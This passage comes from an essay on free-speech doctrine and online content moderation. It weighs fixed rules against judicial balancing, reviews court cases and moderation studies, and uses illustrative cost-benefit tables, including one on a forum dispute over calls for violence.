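If dangerous speech is common, or the harm from missing it is very large, a mediocre judge does more good than the rule. The rule can also fail because it was badly drafted. Legislators can be as biased as judges, and a bad rule repeats their mistake in every case until somebody repeals it. Evasion is a problem for any published rule, as Blasi noticed with Hand's test.

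The example also assumes that a judge is equally good at recognising both kinds of case. A judge who demands strong proof might restrict 6 of the 10 and only 6 of the 90, for a net value of +18, the same as the narrow rule. An anxious judge might restrict 9 of the 10 and 30 of the 90, for a net value of −15. A heavy burden of proof on the government can therefore achieve much of what a rule achieves, as long as judges take it seriously.

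Chilling effects would count against the judges. Suppose five more people withhold harmless speech because nobody can predict the 80% judge's decisions, at a loss of 2 units each. Her net gain of 4 becomes a net loss of 6. If the clearer rule discourages only one person, its net gain is still 16.

Critics of fixed rules can reply that a judge should follow the rule except when she can see that it is wrong. Six of the 10 dangerous cases escape the rule, and it seems perverse to let them all go. If judges could make exceptions that caught three of the six while wrongly restricting two more harmless statements, the exceptions would add 15 − 4 = 11 units. If they caught the same three but wrongly restricted ten, the exceptions would lose 5 units. The case for forbidding exceptions therefore requires evidence that judges are bad at recognizing when an exception is warranted. A judge's certainty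 is not enough to justify an exception, since the judges who make most of the mistakes may feel certain too.

### Rules for times of panic

A judge's accuracy may also vary from year to year. Blasi argued in a 1985 article that courts should design free speech doctrine for what he called pathological periods, when people are least willing to tolerate dissent and governments are most eager to suppress it. He wanted doctrines "consciously designed to counteract the unusual social dynamics" of such periods. A strict rule would give a frightened judge less room to decide that a speaker is too dangerous. It would also make it easier for a braver judge to rule for someone the public hates, since she can say that the rule leaves her no choice.

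The law professor Christina Wells has used research in social psychology to explain why judgment deteriorates at such times. People who see a group as threatening tend to overestimate the probability (P in the formula) that it will do something terrible, especially when the feared harm (L) would be catastrophic. They also rely on one another's judgments, so a mistaken belief can spread through a whole society, including its judges.

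Suppose a judge hears 100 cases a year for nine calm years and is right 90% of the time. She gains 27 units a year, compared with 18 under the narrow rule. In the tenth year, during a panic, prosecutors bring 500 cases and she is right only 60% of the time, so she loses 210 units. Over the decade she gains 33 units, while the rule would have gained 252, even though she did better than the rule in nine of the ten years.

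This calculation assumes that judges will still obey the rule during the panic. If they abandon it in the tenth year and do as badly as they would have by weighing, the rule's total falls to −48, which is worse than hers. *Dennis* gives some reason for worry, since several justices adopted the clear and present danger test but interpreted away most of its danger requirement. Wells also doubts that doctrine can do enough, because judges may give in to fear or prefer not to get involved. The more a rule depends on words like "danger", the easier it is for judges to abandon it without admitting it.

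Eric Posner, a law professor and the son of Richard Posner, raises a second objection in *Stone on ISIS and freedom of speech*. He says it is too easy to call the arrests and deportations of the Red Scare excessive in hindsight, and recalls that after the attacks of September 2001 it was almost impossible to evaluate all the measures a government might take. He argues that a sensible government will usually do things that later look excessive, because too weak a response will lead to deaths, while too strong a response will infringe liberties for a time.

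He is right that a precaution can be reasonable even if it proves unnecessary. In the example above, a correct decision rule would allow up to five mistakes for every two dangerous statements caught. But he assumes that suppressing speech in an emergency saves lives, which is the point in doubt. He also treats the harm as small because it is temporary, even though the *Abrams* defendants faced up to twenty years in prison.

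### "Startling and dangerous"

In 2010 the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that courts should decide whether the First Amendment protects a category of speech by weighing the category's value against its harm to society. The case concerned Robert Stevens, whose business, Dogs of Velvet and Steel, sold videos of pit bulls fighting and attacking other animals. He received a 37-month sentence under a federal statute that punished anyone who sold depictions of animal cruelty with up to five years in prison, unless the depiction had serious artistic, political or similar value.

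In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Stevens* (2010), Chief Justice John Roberts called this proposal "startling and dangerous". He wrote for eight of the nine justices that the First Amendment itself reflects a judgment by the American people that the benefits of limiting the government outweigh the drawbacks, and that no court may revise that judgment because it thinks some speech "is not worth it". He accepted that the Amendment does not protect a few traditional categories of speech, such as fraud, incitement and defamation, and that there might be other, still unidentified categories, but he refused to use a "highly manipulable" balancing test to find them. The leading opinion in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) repeated the point.

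The government had proposed to weigh whole categories of speech, which would have given judges less discretion than weighing each video. So Roberts rejected even the more cautious form of expected-value reasoning that Richard Posner recommends. His own argument still resembles a cost-benefit claim, since he says that the benefits outweigh the costs and that Americans have already settled the matter. This is a serious position about who has authority to decide, but it is weaker as a claim about consequences, because nobody in 1791 could have estimated the effects of selling videos.

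*Qualified Absolutism, Categorical Balancing, and New Categories*, by the law professor Steven Shiffrin, argues that the Court's history is wrong as well. Shiffrin says that judges created the unprotected categories by weighing in the first place. The Court itself had described them as speech of such slight value that the interest in order and morality clearly outweighed any benefit. He also accuses Roberts of distorting an earlier case, *R.A.V. v. St. Paul*. The Court said there that courts were not free to ignore the traditional restrictions, and Roberts quoted it as if it had said they were not free to add new ones. Roberts had anticipated the first point, saying that the older language described the categories and did not set out a test for creating more.

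Shiffrin seems to be right about where the categories came from, but that does not mean judges should keep adding to them. If earlier judges chose reasonably well and frightened or partisan judges would choose badly in future, it makes sense to close the list. Shiffrin answers that the cases are few and the threat to important rights is small. That may be true of dogfighting videos, but the government's proposed test would have applied equally to revolutionary pamphlets.

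The Court refused to weigh the speech's value against its harms, and struck down the statute because it was far too broad. Congress had mainly wanted to stop "crush videos", which show women killing small animals and appeal to a sexual fetish. But the statute covered any depiction of killing an animal if the killing was illegal where the depiction was sold. Hunting is illegal in Washington, D.C., so a shop there could have committed a crime by selling an ordinary hunting magazine. The government estimated annual sales of crush videos at about $1 million, and the National Rifle Association estimated annual sales of hunting magazines at $135 million.

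As with the filter, the targeted material was a small part of a very large, mostly harmless class. The government promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty, but Roberts refused to uphold the law on that basis. His refusal is sensible even on an expected-value view, since a magazine publisher cannot be sure that the next prosecutor will keep the promise. The Court left open whether a law limited to crush videos would be constitutional, and Congress passed a narrower one later that year.

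### Does the incitement test pass a cost-benefit test?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has tried to justify the American rule by the method Roberts rejected. American regulators normally have to show that a regulation's benefits justify its costs. In *Does the Clear and Present Danger Test Survive Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Sunstein (2016) asks why speech should be different and considers three answers. By the "clear and present danger test" he means the incitement test.

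One answer is that nobody can measure the costs and benefits of speech. Sunstein thinks this is a serious difficulty but not a sufficient reason, because officials can still compare them informally. Another answer is that officials will be biased, for instance when the speech criticises them. He gives this more weight but thinks institutional safeguards could reduce the bias. In the example of the 100 cases, the safeguards would have to be very good to beat the narrow rule. An independent panel that raised accuracy from 75% to 85% would turn a loss of 7.5 into a gain of 15.5, which is still slightly less than the narrow rule's gain.

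The answer he prefers is that the test has done little harm, because the speech it prevents the government from suppressing, though there is a lot of it, has not been very harmful in practice. He thinks this was probably true of the United States from 1960 to 2001. He doubts that it still holds for terrorist recruitment, and the published version of the article extends this doubt to pro-terrorist speech and certain kinds of fake news.

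This makes the rule's justification depend on facts that can change. Such a defense is attractive because we know what evidence would count against it, but that evidence is hard to get. Few attacks could be shown to follow from protected speech, but the same would be true if speech had caused a fair number of attacks that nobody could trace to it. Sunstein's period also begins nine years before the incitement test existed. The case for a change since 2001 is hard to test too, because the fact that terrorists recruit online doesn't show how many recruits they would have found without the internet.

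Sunstein had raised the subject the year before, when the Islamic State was using social media to attract followers. In *Sunstein & Posner Moving Censorship from “Off the Wall” to “On the Wall”*, Blackman (2015) quotes him as asking whether the benefit of extreme speech "might be dwarfed by the cost" if it creates a real risk of many deaths. According to The Nation's *ISIS Is Changing Our Attitude Toward Free Speech, but Not Guns*, he raised the alternative of suppressing "explicit or direct incitement to violence, even if no harm is imminent". Eric Posner went much further and proposed making it illegal to read websites that glorify the Islamic State.

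Sunstein's alternative is close to a fixed rule. A judge would look mainly at whether the speaker explicitly urged violence, as under Hand's test in *Masses*, and would not have to predict when the violence might happen. The choice is therefore between two rules, and the 100 cases can help to compare them. Suppose the present rule restricts 4 of the 10 dangerous statements, and dropping the imminence requirement would raise that to 7. Restricting the three extra statements is worth 15 units, so the change is worthwhile if it wrongly restricts at most seven more harmless ones.

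It might restrict many more than seven. Explicit calls for violence include a lot of bluster that leads to nothing, and the imminence requirement screens out most of it. Officials also find it hard to pretend that a riot is about to start when the street is empty, but they can easily claim that a speech may lead to violence some day. Governments used that claim against socialists and labour organisers before the incitement test. But a recruiter can work through private messages for months, and a test limited to the next few hours will miss him. A narrow rule against recruiting for a violent organisation would deal with him better than a rule covering all violent speech.

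### Bright lines that favour the government

The law professor Ronald Krotoszynski points out that many fixed rules in American free-speech law favor the government over speakers. When speakers want to use something the government controls, such as a building, a job or a school, a rule that removes judges' discretion nearly always lets the government win. He argues that the Supreme Court under Chief Justices William Rehnquist and John Roberts has replaced balancing tests with such rules, and so reduced protection for people who cannot afford to speak in other ways.

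His evidence comes from three areas.

| Where people speak | Earlier approach | Later bright-line rule |
|---|---|---|
| Public property | The government had to justify excluding speech that did not disrupt the normal use of the place | The government may close most property unless it is a traditional place for public debate, such as a street or park |
| Public employment | Judges weighed an employee's interest in speaking on public matters against disruption at work | Employees have no protection for what they say as part of their official duties |
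| Public schools | Schools could restrict speech that threatened substantial disruption | Schools may also restrict lewd speech, speech in school-run activities and apparent advocacy of illegal drugs |

In the 1960s the Court overturned the convictions of civil rights protesters who had stood silently for about fifteen minutes in a segregated public library in Louisiana without disturbing its work. Krotoszynski thinks they would lose today, because a library is not a traditional place for protest. A federal appeals court has held that the marble plaza in front of the Supreme Court is not a public forum, although it is open to the public day and night.

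The change is just as clear for employees. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Court protected a teacher who had criticised his school district in a letter to a newspaper, although the letter contained some errors. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), it gave no protection to a prosecutor who had complained in a memo that a police officer might have lied to obtain a search warrant. Speech that exposes misconduct inside a government office can be extremely valuable to voters, so a rule that ignores its value may deprive them of a great deal.

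Krotoszynski can be right about these areas without refuting the argument for fixed rules. In the 100 cases, always restricting speech loses 130 units, while even the 75% judge loses only 7.5. Weighing by mediocre judges is therefore much better than a rule that protects no speech, though worse than one that protects most of it. Krotoszynski's cases also mostly concern disruption and inconvenience rather than violence, so a wrong decision to allow speech usually does less harm.

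Krotoszynski would keep strict rules against censorship, including those against punishing speech for its viewpoint, as a minimum protection, and add balancing on top for people who need the government's help to be heard. This is compatible with Blasi's argument, since a panicking judge could withhold the extra help but could not allow censorship that the strict rules forbid. The balancing also addresses the disadvantage of speakers with little money. When the government closes a square to demonstrators, a rich organisation can rent a hall, but a poor one may have nowhere else to go.

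He admits that balancing will produce inconsistent results, and that the losers may suspect bias. A head teacher in a racially tense school might reasonably expect trouble from T-shirts supporting Donald Trump or Black Lives Matter, but none from one supporting Tom Steyer, a minor candidate for president in 2020. If she bans the first two and permits the third, she will seem to be taking sides. She could avoid this by banning every political T-shirt, but that would include shirts that would have caused no trouble.

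## Comparing the options between a ban and full permission

A head teacher who expects trouble over political T-shirts can take intermediate positions between banning them all and leaving them unrestricted. She could forbid only the shirts that threaten somebody, forbid political shirts in the week of an election, or allow every shirt and punish any pupil who starts a fight. Officials and moderators who worry about violence have a similar range of options, and some of these may prevent most of the harm that a ban would prevent while suppressing far less speech.

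### Narrower rules

A platform could restrict a smaller category by removing specific calls for violence, which name a target, a time or a method, and leaving up general advocacy, such as an argument that a revolution would be justified. Suppose users post 1,000 defences of violence a month, and 50 of them name a target. If those 50 account for 80% of the expected harm, the platform can prevent that share by removing 5% of the posts. Removing the other 950 as well would prevent only the remaining 20%. In this example, a post that names a target carries, on average, about 76 times the expected harm of one that doesn't.

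A narrower rule works only if moderators can recognise what it covers. A home address is easy to spot, whereas Huemer's rule against lies requires moderators to guess what the writer believes. Speakers can also adapt. Someone who knows the platform removes addresses may instead write that everybody knows where the man lives.

Rules about time and place restrict when or where people may speak, not what they may say. A town could keep demonstrators 100 metres from the corn dealer's house. They could still shout the same slogans in the next street, so the town may greatly reduce the danger while suppressing little speech. The loss is larger when the place is part of the message. Strikers who accuse a factory owner of cheating them would lose most of their audience if the town moved them from the factory gate to a field.

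Platforms can also restrict speech by place, blocking a post in only one country. This makes sense if the same words are dangerous in a country close to civil war and harmless elsewhere. In *Governing Online Speech*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021) lists country-level blocking among many measures between leaving a post up and taking it down, and points out that governments have traditionally had far fewer options.

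### Reduced reach and labels

Most of the measures on Douek's list change how many people see a post or what they see beside it. A platform can stop recommending the post, make it harder to forward, put a warning screen in front of it, or stop paying its author. Facebook reported an 80% cut in views of stories that fact-checkers had disputed, WhatsApp reported a 70% cut in the spread of viral messages after it set new limits on forwarding, and YouTube reported a 70% drop in the time people spent watching recommended videos that nearly broke its rules.

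These figures measure views rather than harm. If every viewer is equally likely to turn violent, a 70% fall in views prevents 70% of the violence. But the people who still find the post may be the ones who went looking for it. They are probably more dangerous than those who would have come across it by accident, so the violence might hardly fall.

Reducing a post's reach also suppresses more than defenders of the measure sometimes admit. The author can still publish, but a post that loses 70% of its readers may lose about 70% of its value to readers. If the platform doesn't tell her that it has reduced her reach, she can't appeal. The measure is most attractive when the platform itself is recommending the post to people who never asked for it, because they lose little if the recommendations stop.

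Labels add information and leave the post in place. They can reduce violence only to the extent that the violence depends on a false belief, such as a rumour that the dealer is hoarding grain. A "lacks context" label would be useless on a call to burn down his house. Labels can also mislead. Douek cites research showing that when a platform puts warnings on some false headlines, readers find the unlabelled ones more credible.

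### Counter-speech

Counter-speech means using more speech to answer hostile speech or try to prevent it. American lawyers trace the idea to a 1927 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis, who thought the government should suppress harmful speech only when further speech could not deal with the harm (Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger, 2025). *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content*, the paper that recounts this history, lists 25 strategies, including jokes, corrections, sympathy for the speaker and support for the victim.

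The evidence for these strategies is mixed. Reconquista Internet, a German group, organised replies to a far-right "troll army". One research team found that the group's members often copied the hostile tone they were supposed to counter, while another found the group effective. In a small experiment on videos answering hateful content, humour did no better than a serious message, and it sometimes made viewers quicker to react to hate. A moderator who encourages counter-speech without saying what kind could therefore make things worse.

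Replies also come late, since somebody has to find the hateful post first. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic et al., 2026) tested a message that people saw in advance. The researchers studied 73,136 users of X in Nigeria who had posted, shared or liked at least two posts expressing hatred of a Nigerian ethnic group. They grouped users who often mentioned one another into clusters and randomly chose which clusters to target, with some individual exceptions. For 20 weeks from November 2023, they paid X to show the targeted users a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities encouraged better behaviour. X delivered it to only 45.8% of them.

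During the campaign, the targeted users produced or shared 2.5% fewer hateful posts than the others. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time. Since more than half of the targeted users never received the video, Jahani and colleagues estimate that it reduced hateful posts by 5.5% among those who did. About three-quarters of the reduction lasted for the four months they measured after the campaign.

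This is good evidence that the campaign had an effect, but perhaps not quite the intended one. The targeted users' total posts fell by 4.6%, more than their hateful posts did, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The videos may simply have made people use X less. Nobody forced them to, so they probably lost little, but their readers lost harmless posts as well as hateful ones.

The campaign reduced hateful posts by 3.2% among users whose posts had been less hateful than average for the group, but the researchers found no significant effect among the more hateful half. They did not measure violence, but if it fell in proportion to hateful posts, the campaign would have prevented one attack in 40. It would have prevented fewer if the most hateful users are also the most dangerous.

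Jahani and colleagues also found a more encouraging result for 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts the participants had often shared. For each additional percentage point of an account's audience that the researchers targeted, participants shared 2.9% fewer of its hateful posts. People outside the experiment shared 2.1% fewer, though that result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers extrapolate from these one-point effects to estimate that sharing of these accounts' hateful posts fell by about 53% on average. This estimate is much less certain than the others because it assumes that the effect of one point holds over a wide range.

 

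Jahani and colleagues suspect that X's ranking system caused this by showing a post to fewer people overall when targeted users shared it less. If so, the counter-speech worked partly by reducing how many people saw the post.

Even a small effect can justify a measure that removes no posts and costs little. For comparison, Germany's Network Enforcement Act reduced hateful tweets by about 10% in a similar group of users, but by threatening companies with large fines. A government or platform can also combine counter-speech with a narrow rule, for example by showing users a celebrity video and also removing posts that name a target.

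### Before publication or afterwards

A platform can block a post before anyone sees it, or let people publish and penalise them afterwards. If the post is harmful, blocking seems obviously better. Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, explain the appeal of blocking with an imaginary button that makes a man lose interest in attacking somebody. Nearly everyone would press it, since the victim escapes injury and the attacker escapes prison.

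But suppose the button prevents every assault, and the law defines assault, as Canada's does, as any intentional touching without consent. The button would then also prevent comforting hugs and pats on the back. A filter that blocks posts as people upload them has the same problem when its rule is too broad. A court that acts afterwards can look at what happened and choose not to punish harmless acts.

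Chiao and Harel add a less familiar reason for waiting. When someone breaks a rule and others have to decide whether to punish him, they can also ask whether they still want the rule. A filter that prevents every breach removes that opportunity, which matters most for rules that may be mistaken. Martin Luther King's appeals to break segregation ordinances forced people to reconsider the ordinances, which they could hardly have done if a filter had blocked the appeals from being published.

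They conclude that prevention is most appropriate for narrowly defined, high-stakes acts where people agree on the rule and are likely to keep agreeing. A list of addresses of people to kill meets these conditions, but an essay defending revolution does not. High volume also favours prevention by detailed rules, since users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Removing a post minutes after a user reports it is a compromise, though it comes close to prevention if few people have seen the post.

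Penalties after publication can be civil or criminal. In a civil case, the injured person sues for money and usually has to show only that her claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and may imprison the speaker.

An advantage of civil liability is that it usually requires actual harm, so most empty bluster never reaches a court. It also leaves officials less power to choose which critics to pursue. But lawsuits do little to deter a fanatic with no money, and rich plaintiffs can use them to threaten newspapers. And if speakers have to pay for all the harm they cause while most of the benefit goes to other people, they will say too little.

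Liability for platforms distorts decisions even more. Douek points out that a company gains almost nothing from any single post, so it will remove too many if it can be held liable for leaving one up. She would rather have regulators check whether a company's whole system works than punish it for individual mistakes.

### Proportionality

Courts in Canada and much of Europe assess restrictions on speech by a method called proportionality. According to Douek, it is the dominant way of deciding cases about rights everywhere except the United States. The details differ between countries, but the government usually has to get through five steps:

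1. It must have stated the restriction plainly and publicly in advance.
2. The restriction must have a legitimate purpose, such as protecting people from violence.
3. It must actually help to achieve that purpose.
4. It must restrict no more speech than is necessary.
5. Its benefits must be important enough to justify what it does to speech.

Canada's Criminal Code, for example, forbids public statements that wilfully promote hatred against an identifiable group. Showing that hatred is harmful would satisfy only the second step. A government defending the law must also show that prosecutions reduce hatred, that a milder law would not be enough, and that the reduction in hatred justifies the loss of speech.

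Only the fifth step resembles an expected-value calculation, and a restriction that fails an earlier step never reaches it. A secret order to a printer could save lives and still fail because nobody had published the rule. The third step tests whether the restriction prevents any of the harm, which the simple version of the Hand formula assumes. The fourth requires the government to consider alternatives.

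Taken literally, though, the fourth step can miss the best alternative. In the newsletter example, the town can argue that the full ban is necessary because the rule against naming people to attack would avert 1.8 units less harm. The ban's benefits also exceed its losses, so it passes the fifth step, even though the narrower rule has the larger net gain. To avoid this, a court should ask at the fifth step whether averting the extra 1.8 units of harm justifies losing another 3.5 units.

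The objection that safety and speech have no common unit applies here too. Justice Antonin Scalia compared balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Douek replies that judges who sort speech into categories make the same comparisons when they draw the categories, only less openly. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks categories avoid value judgments, but it is weaker against Blasi's argument for making those judgments before a panic.

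### Douek's argument about platforms

Douek argues that large platforms have already moved towards proportionality, mostly without admitting it. In their early years, they borrowed the American approach and treated a user's right to post as overriding other interests, with a few narrow exceptions. By 2020 they were openly weighing speech against safety. Facebook, which had long refused to ban Holocaust denial, banned it that October, and Mark Zuckerberg described the new policy as the right balance.

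Douek's second principle is probability. In the last three months of 2020, Facebook acted on over 105 million pieces of content, not counting spam and fake accounts. Nobody can make that many decisions without mistakes, so a platform has to choose which mistakes it would rather make. When Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks in March 2020, its software blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while some scammers' advertisements kept running. Critics could cite either error as proof of failure. Douek thinks they should have asked how common each error was, and whether stopping more scammers justified blocking some volunteers.

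A rule that looks proportionate on paper may not be once a company enforces it, so judging proportionality requires considering the probability of enforcement errors. Removing specific calls for violence suppresses little speech if moderators recognise them reliably, but a lot if software also removes news reports that quote them. Douek therefore wants platforms to give reasons for their rules, publish their error rates, provide ways to correct mistakes, and use the least restrictive measure that works.

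She declines to offer a formula or commit to numerical cost-benefit analysis, and she admits that platforms are poorly qualified to weigh public interests and have their own profits at stake. Openness would not remove these problems, but it would be a real improvement because outsiders could see what the company had weighed and argue with it. A company that publishes its reasons can still strike the wrong balance, however, and nobody can tell from error rates alone which rate is acceptable.

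Douek (2022) goes further in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, arguing that regulators should focus on the decisions companies make before any particular case arises, not on correcting individual errors. As its title implies, the reply *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* disputes her account of what earlier scholars believed.

### Choosing how strict to be

Many restrictions can be tightened by degrees. The economic rule is to keep tightening until the next step would do more harm than it prevents, where the harm includes lost speech, official mistakes and the expense of enforcement.

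Suppose the town is deciding how far to keep demonstrators from the corn dealer's house.

| Distance | Harm prevented | Cost | Extra harm prevented by this step | Extra cost of this step | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 50 metres | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 metres | 9 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 150 metres | 10.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 200 metres | 11 | 7 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
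| 250 metres | 11.2 | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.2 |

The town should stop at 100 metres, because the next 50 would prevent 1.5 units of harm but lose 2 units of benefit. A limit of 250 metres would still be better than none, so it would pass Posner's 1986 test, even though the town would give up more than four-fifths of the possible gain.

Posner's later formula expresses the marginal rule. Price reproduces it as

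A_x − B_x = −(pH / (1 + d)^n + O)_x

Here x is the strictness of the regulation, and the subscript x means the change in a quantity when the regulation becomes slightly stricter. A is the cost of regulating, B is the benefit of the speech, and O is the offence it causes. The fraction is the expected harm, discounted for delay at rate d as in the earlier formula.

Stricter regulation reduces the benefits of speech, so B_x is negative, and subtracting it adds the lost benefits to the cost. Stricter regulation also reduces harm and offence, and the minus sign on the right makes that reduction positive. The best level of strictness is therefore the point where the extra cost of regulating plus the extra benefits of speech lost equals the extra harm and offence prevented. According to Price, Posner is inclined to leave offence out because it is often a by-product of speech that challenges important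 beliefs.

The rule assumes that each step does less good than the one before. This is often plausible, since officials can deal with the most dangerous speech first, but it isn't always true. Militia violence in Rwanda seemed to rise sharply only once most of a village could hear the radio. Suppose that silencing half of a station's broadcasts would prevent 1 unit of harm but cause 2, while silencing all of them would prevent 20 but cause 5. Someone who tightened the restriction step by step would reject the first step and miss a net gain of 15. Comparing the totals for every option is safer.

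### When an extreme is best

Allowing everything is the best choice when even the mildest restriction would do more harm than it prevents, as it probably would for scholarly essays on tyrannicide. It can also be the best choice when enforcement has a large fixed cost. If a small forum would have to recruit and train moderators at a cost of 5 units, a rule that prevents 3 units of harm isn't worth having, however little speech it removes.

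A complete ban is best when even the last increase in restriction prevents more harm than it causes. Offers to pay for a murder are a clear example, because leaving some of them legal would protect almost nothing of value. Spam is almost as clear an example. Douek observes that filters sometimes block legitimate email, but nearly everyone accepts those mistakes because unfiltered spam would crowd out everything else.

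A ban on a category still leaves open how aggressively to enforce it. Almost everybody agrees that platforms should remove sexual images of children, but Cloudflare's tool for detecting known images lets each website decide how close a match has to be to be flagged. A looser setting catches more altered copies but also produces more false alarms, which can overwhelm the people who investigate them.

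A ban or full permission also becomes more attractive when nobody can apply the rules in between. Douek suggests that live video of violence may be so harmful, and so hard to moderate in real time, that platforms should offer live broadcasting less widely. Similarly, if moderators cannot tell a specific threat from a song lyric, a rule against specific threats could do worse than either having no rule or removing the feature people use to send threats.

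### A forum's dispute over calls for violence

A dispute on LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry that advanced AI could destroy humanity, shows how such a comparison might work. Mikhail Samin, who runs two small AI nonprofits, criticised the forum's policy on calls for violence in a post on 25 May 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He disclosed that he had been in conflict with Oliver Habryka, the forum's head moderator. The post was unpopular, scoring −5, and drew 21 comments.

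Samin understood the policy as allowing even specific calls for violence, as long as other members could downvote them and argue against them. He called it a false dichotomy to think that a forum must either permit calls to kill particular people or forbid all discussion of when violence is justified. He wanted LessWrong to keep the discussion and remove the specific calls.

Habryka agreed that this would be a false dichotomy but said he had never proposed it. If someone invited readers to help firebomb an office the next day, he would very likely delete the comment and report it to the police. The moderators had already stopped one user from sending private messages. His policy covered only advocacy of violence in general terms against fairly large groups, and he expected to decide other cases as they arose. Samin apologised for misunderstanding him.

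Both men therefore favoured an intermediate position but disagreed about what deters people. Habryka thought it better for people to advocate violence in the open, where everyone could see how strongly the community rejected it. The LessWrong developer jimrandomh made a similar argument. He was hardly worried that anyone would persuade members to commit violence, but he feared visible censorship would make people think others secretly sympathised. He compared deleting such posts to destroying police body-camera footage.

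Samin was more worried that people already willing to use violence would find each other. He also doubted that visible disapproval proved much, since members who supported violence would have legal and reputational reasons to hide their support. His first point fits the evidence from Germany and Rwanda that speech may lead to violence partly by helping attackers coordinate. It is a strong reason to remove contact details and invitations but a weak reason to remove arguments. In response to the comparison with police footage, he suggested that moderators could remove a comment from the discussion and keep it in a log or send it to the police.

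Nobody in the dispute estimated the harms or costs. The following figures are invented to show how the options could compare.

| Policy | Harm prevented | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduce the reach of posts advocating violence | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Remove specific calls for violence | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Ban all discussion of violence | 7 | 9 | −2 |

The full ban causes large losses because it would stop members from discussing wars, self-defence or why attacking AI companies would be wrong. Someone who compared only the two extremes would allow everything, since 0 is better than −2, and would miss the gain of 4 from removing specific calls. Applying the marginal rule also leads to removal. Moving from reduced reach to removal prevents 3 more units of harm and adds 1 unit of loss, while moving from removal to a full ban prevents only 1 more unit of harm and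 adds 7 units of loss.

This conclusion holds even if the estimates are fairly far off. The full ban would have to prevent more than 13 units of harm to be better than removing specific calls. Removal is better than reduced reach as long as it prevents more than 4 units.

But suppose Habryka's theory applies even to specific calls, and open disapproval was preventing most of the harm. Removing the calls would also remove the disapproval, so it might prevent only 1 unit of harm. Removal would then have a net gain of −1, and reduced reach would be the best option with a gain of 2, assuming readers can still see the replies and the low score. If reducing a post's reach hides those too, and so prevents less than 1 unit of harm, the forum should allow everything.

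The choice depends largely on whether disapproval deters the few people who might act, which is hard to observe. Samin suggested an anonymous survey of established members to find out whether they really oppose violence. If nearly all of them do, the moderators could publish the result to show readers that the community disapproves, without leaving the calls for violence up.

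## Why intermediate positions are overlooked

On LessWrong, Samin and Habryka both wanted something between a ban and full permission, but at first they argued as if only one of them did. In other disputes, one side opposes any limits because a ban would silence a lot of valuable speech, while the other supports a ban because some speech gets people killed. Both conclusions follow only if a ban and full permission are the only options, and wrongly assuming this is a false dilemma.

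In the newsletter example with P at 0.5%, the council should reject the full ban, but if it then made this mistake and did nothing, it would miss a net gain of 1.5 units from the narrower rule against naming people as targets for attack.

It is hard to say how common false dilemmas are, because nobody seems to have counted how many people argue this way. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, write that Americans often debate moderation as a choice between liberty and censorship. They quote Elon Musk calling moderation "a propaganda word for censorship", which shows that at least one very influential person frames it like this.

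A broad survey question can also hide intermediate positions. The Institute for Governance and Civics (2025) asked Americans in September whether speech should sometimes be restricted when it conflicts with inclusion. The country looks divided, since 37% agreed and 43% disagreed. But "sometimes" could cover anything from an office rule against slurs to a prison sentence for an insult, so two people who agreed may want very different policies.

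### What people choose when they have more options

In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) asked 2,564 Americans whether they would protect free expression or stop disinformation if they had to choose. They split almost evenly, with 47% choosing free expression. Each person also judged 16 invented cases in which someone had posted falsehoods about an election, vaccines, climate change or the Holocaust.

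People agreed much more about the cases. They removed the posts 58% of the time for climate change denial and 71% for Holocaust denial. Even among those who had put free expression first, a majority removed Holocaust denial. People were less willing to suspend the account, and a warning was the most popular response on every topic.

Theocharis and colleagues showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post saying that members of some group should be punished and calling them "filthy animals", and offered five options for how the platform should respond. About 72% wanted it to remove the post or suspend the account, 21% preferred a warning label or reduced reach, and 7% would have left the post alone. In the United States, 56% chose removal or suspension and 14% would have left the post alone.

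Theocharis and colleagues conclude that most users do not see moderation as a choice between absolute free speech and censorship. Their data support this only weakly, because all respondents judged the same extreme post. A respondent who would ban all hostile speech would have given the same answer as one who would remove only the worst of it.

Studies that vary the post are more informative. In *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024) showed some Americans a threat to punch a devoutly Christian pickup driver in the face. About 25% wanted the platform to add a warning label, 8% wanted it to remove the post, 6% to reduce the post's reach and 6% to suspend the account. The rest, a little over half, wanted no action. So most of those who wanted the platform to act chose the label, one of the mildest options.

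### Wrong, removable and illegal

People may also overlook intermediate positions because they confuse three questions: whether something is wrong to say, whether a forum should remove it, and whether the law should punish it. Someone who calls a post "unacceptable" could mean any of these. If one person means that the post is cruel and another thinks they mean its author should go to prison, the two may argue about imprisonment even though neither has proposed it.

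Overlooking intermediate positions is a mistake, because criticism, moderation and legal action have very different downsides. A cruel joke may deserve criticism without being worth a moderator's time, and a post worth deleting may not be worth a trial.

*Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) found that people can judge how hateful a post is separately from what should be done about it. In 2019, the researchers showed 2,622 Germans and Americans eight invented posts each, ranging from mildly discriminatory remarks to calls for killing. Participants rated how hateful each post was, then chose what the platform should do and whether the author should face any further penalty.

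| Response to the posts | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| No action by the platform | 47% | 37% |
| Permanent ban from the platform | 11% | 12% |
| No penalty beyond the platform | 84% | 71% |
| Fine | 9% | 21% |
| Prison | 2% | 4% |

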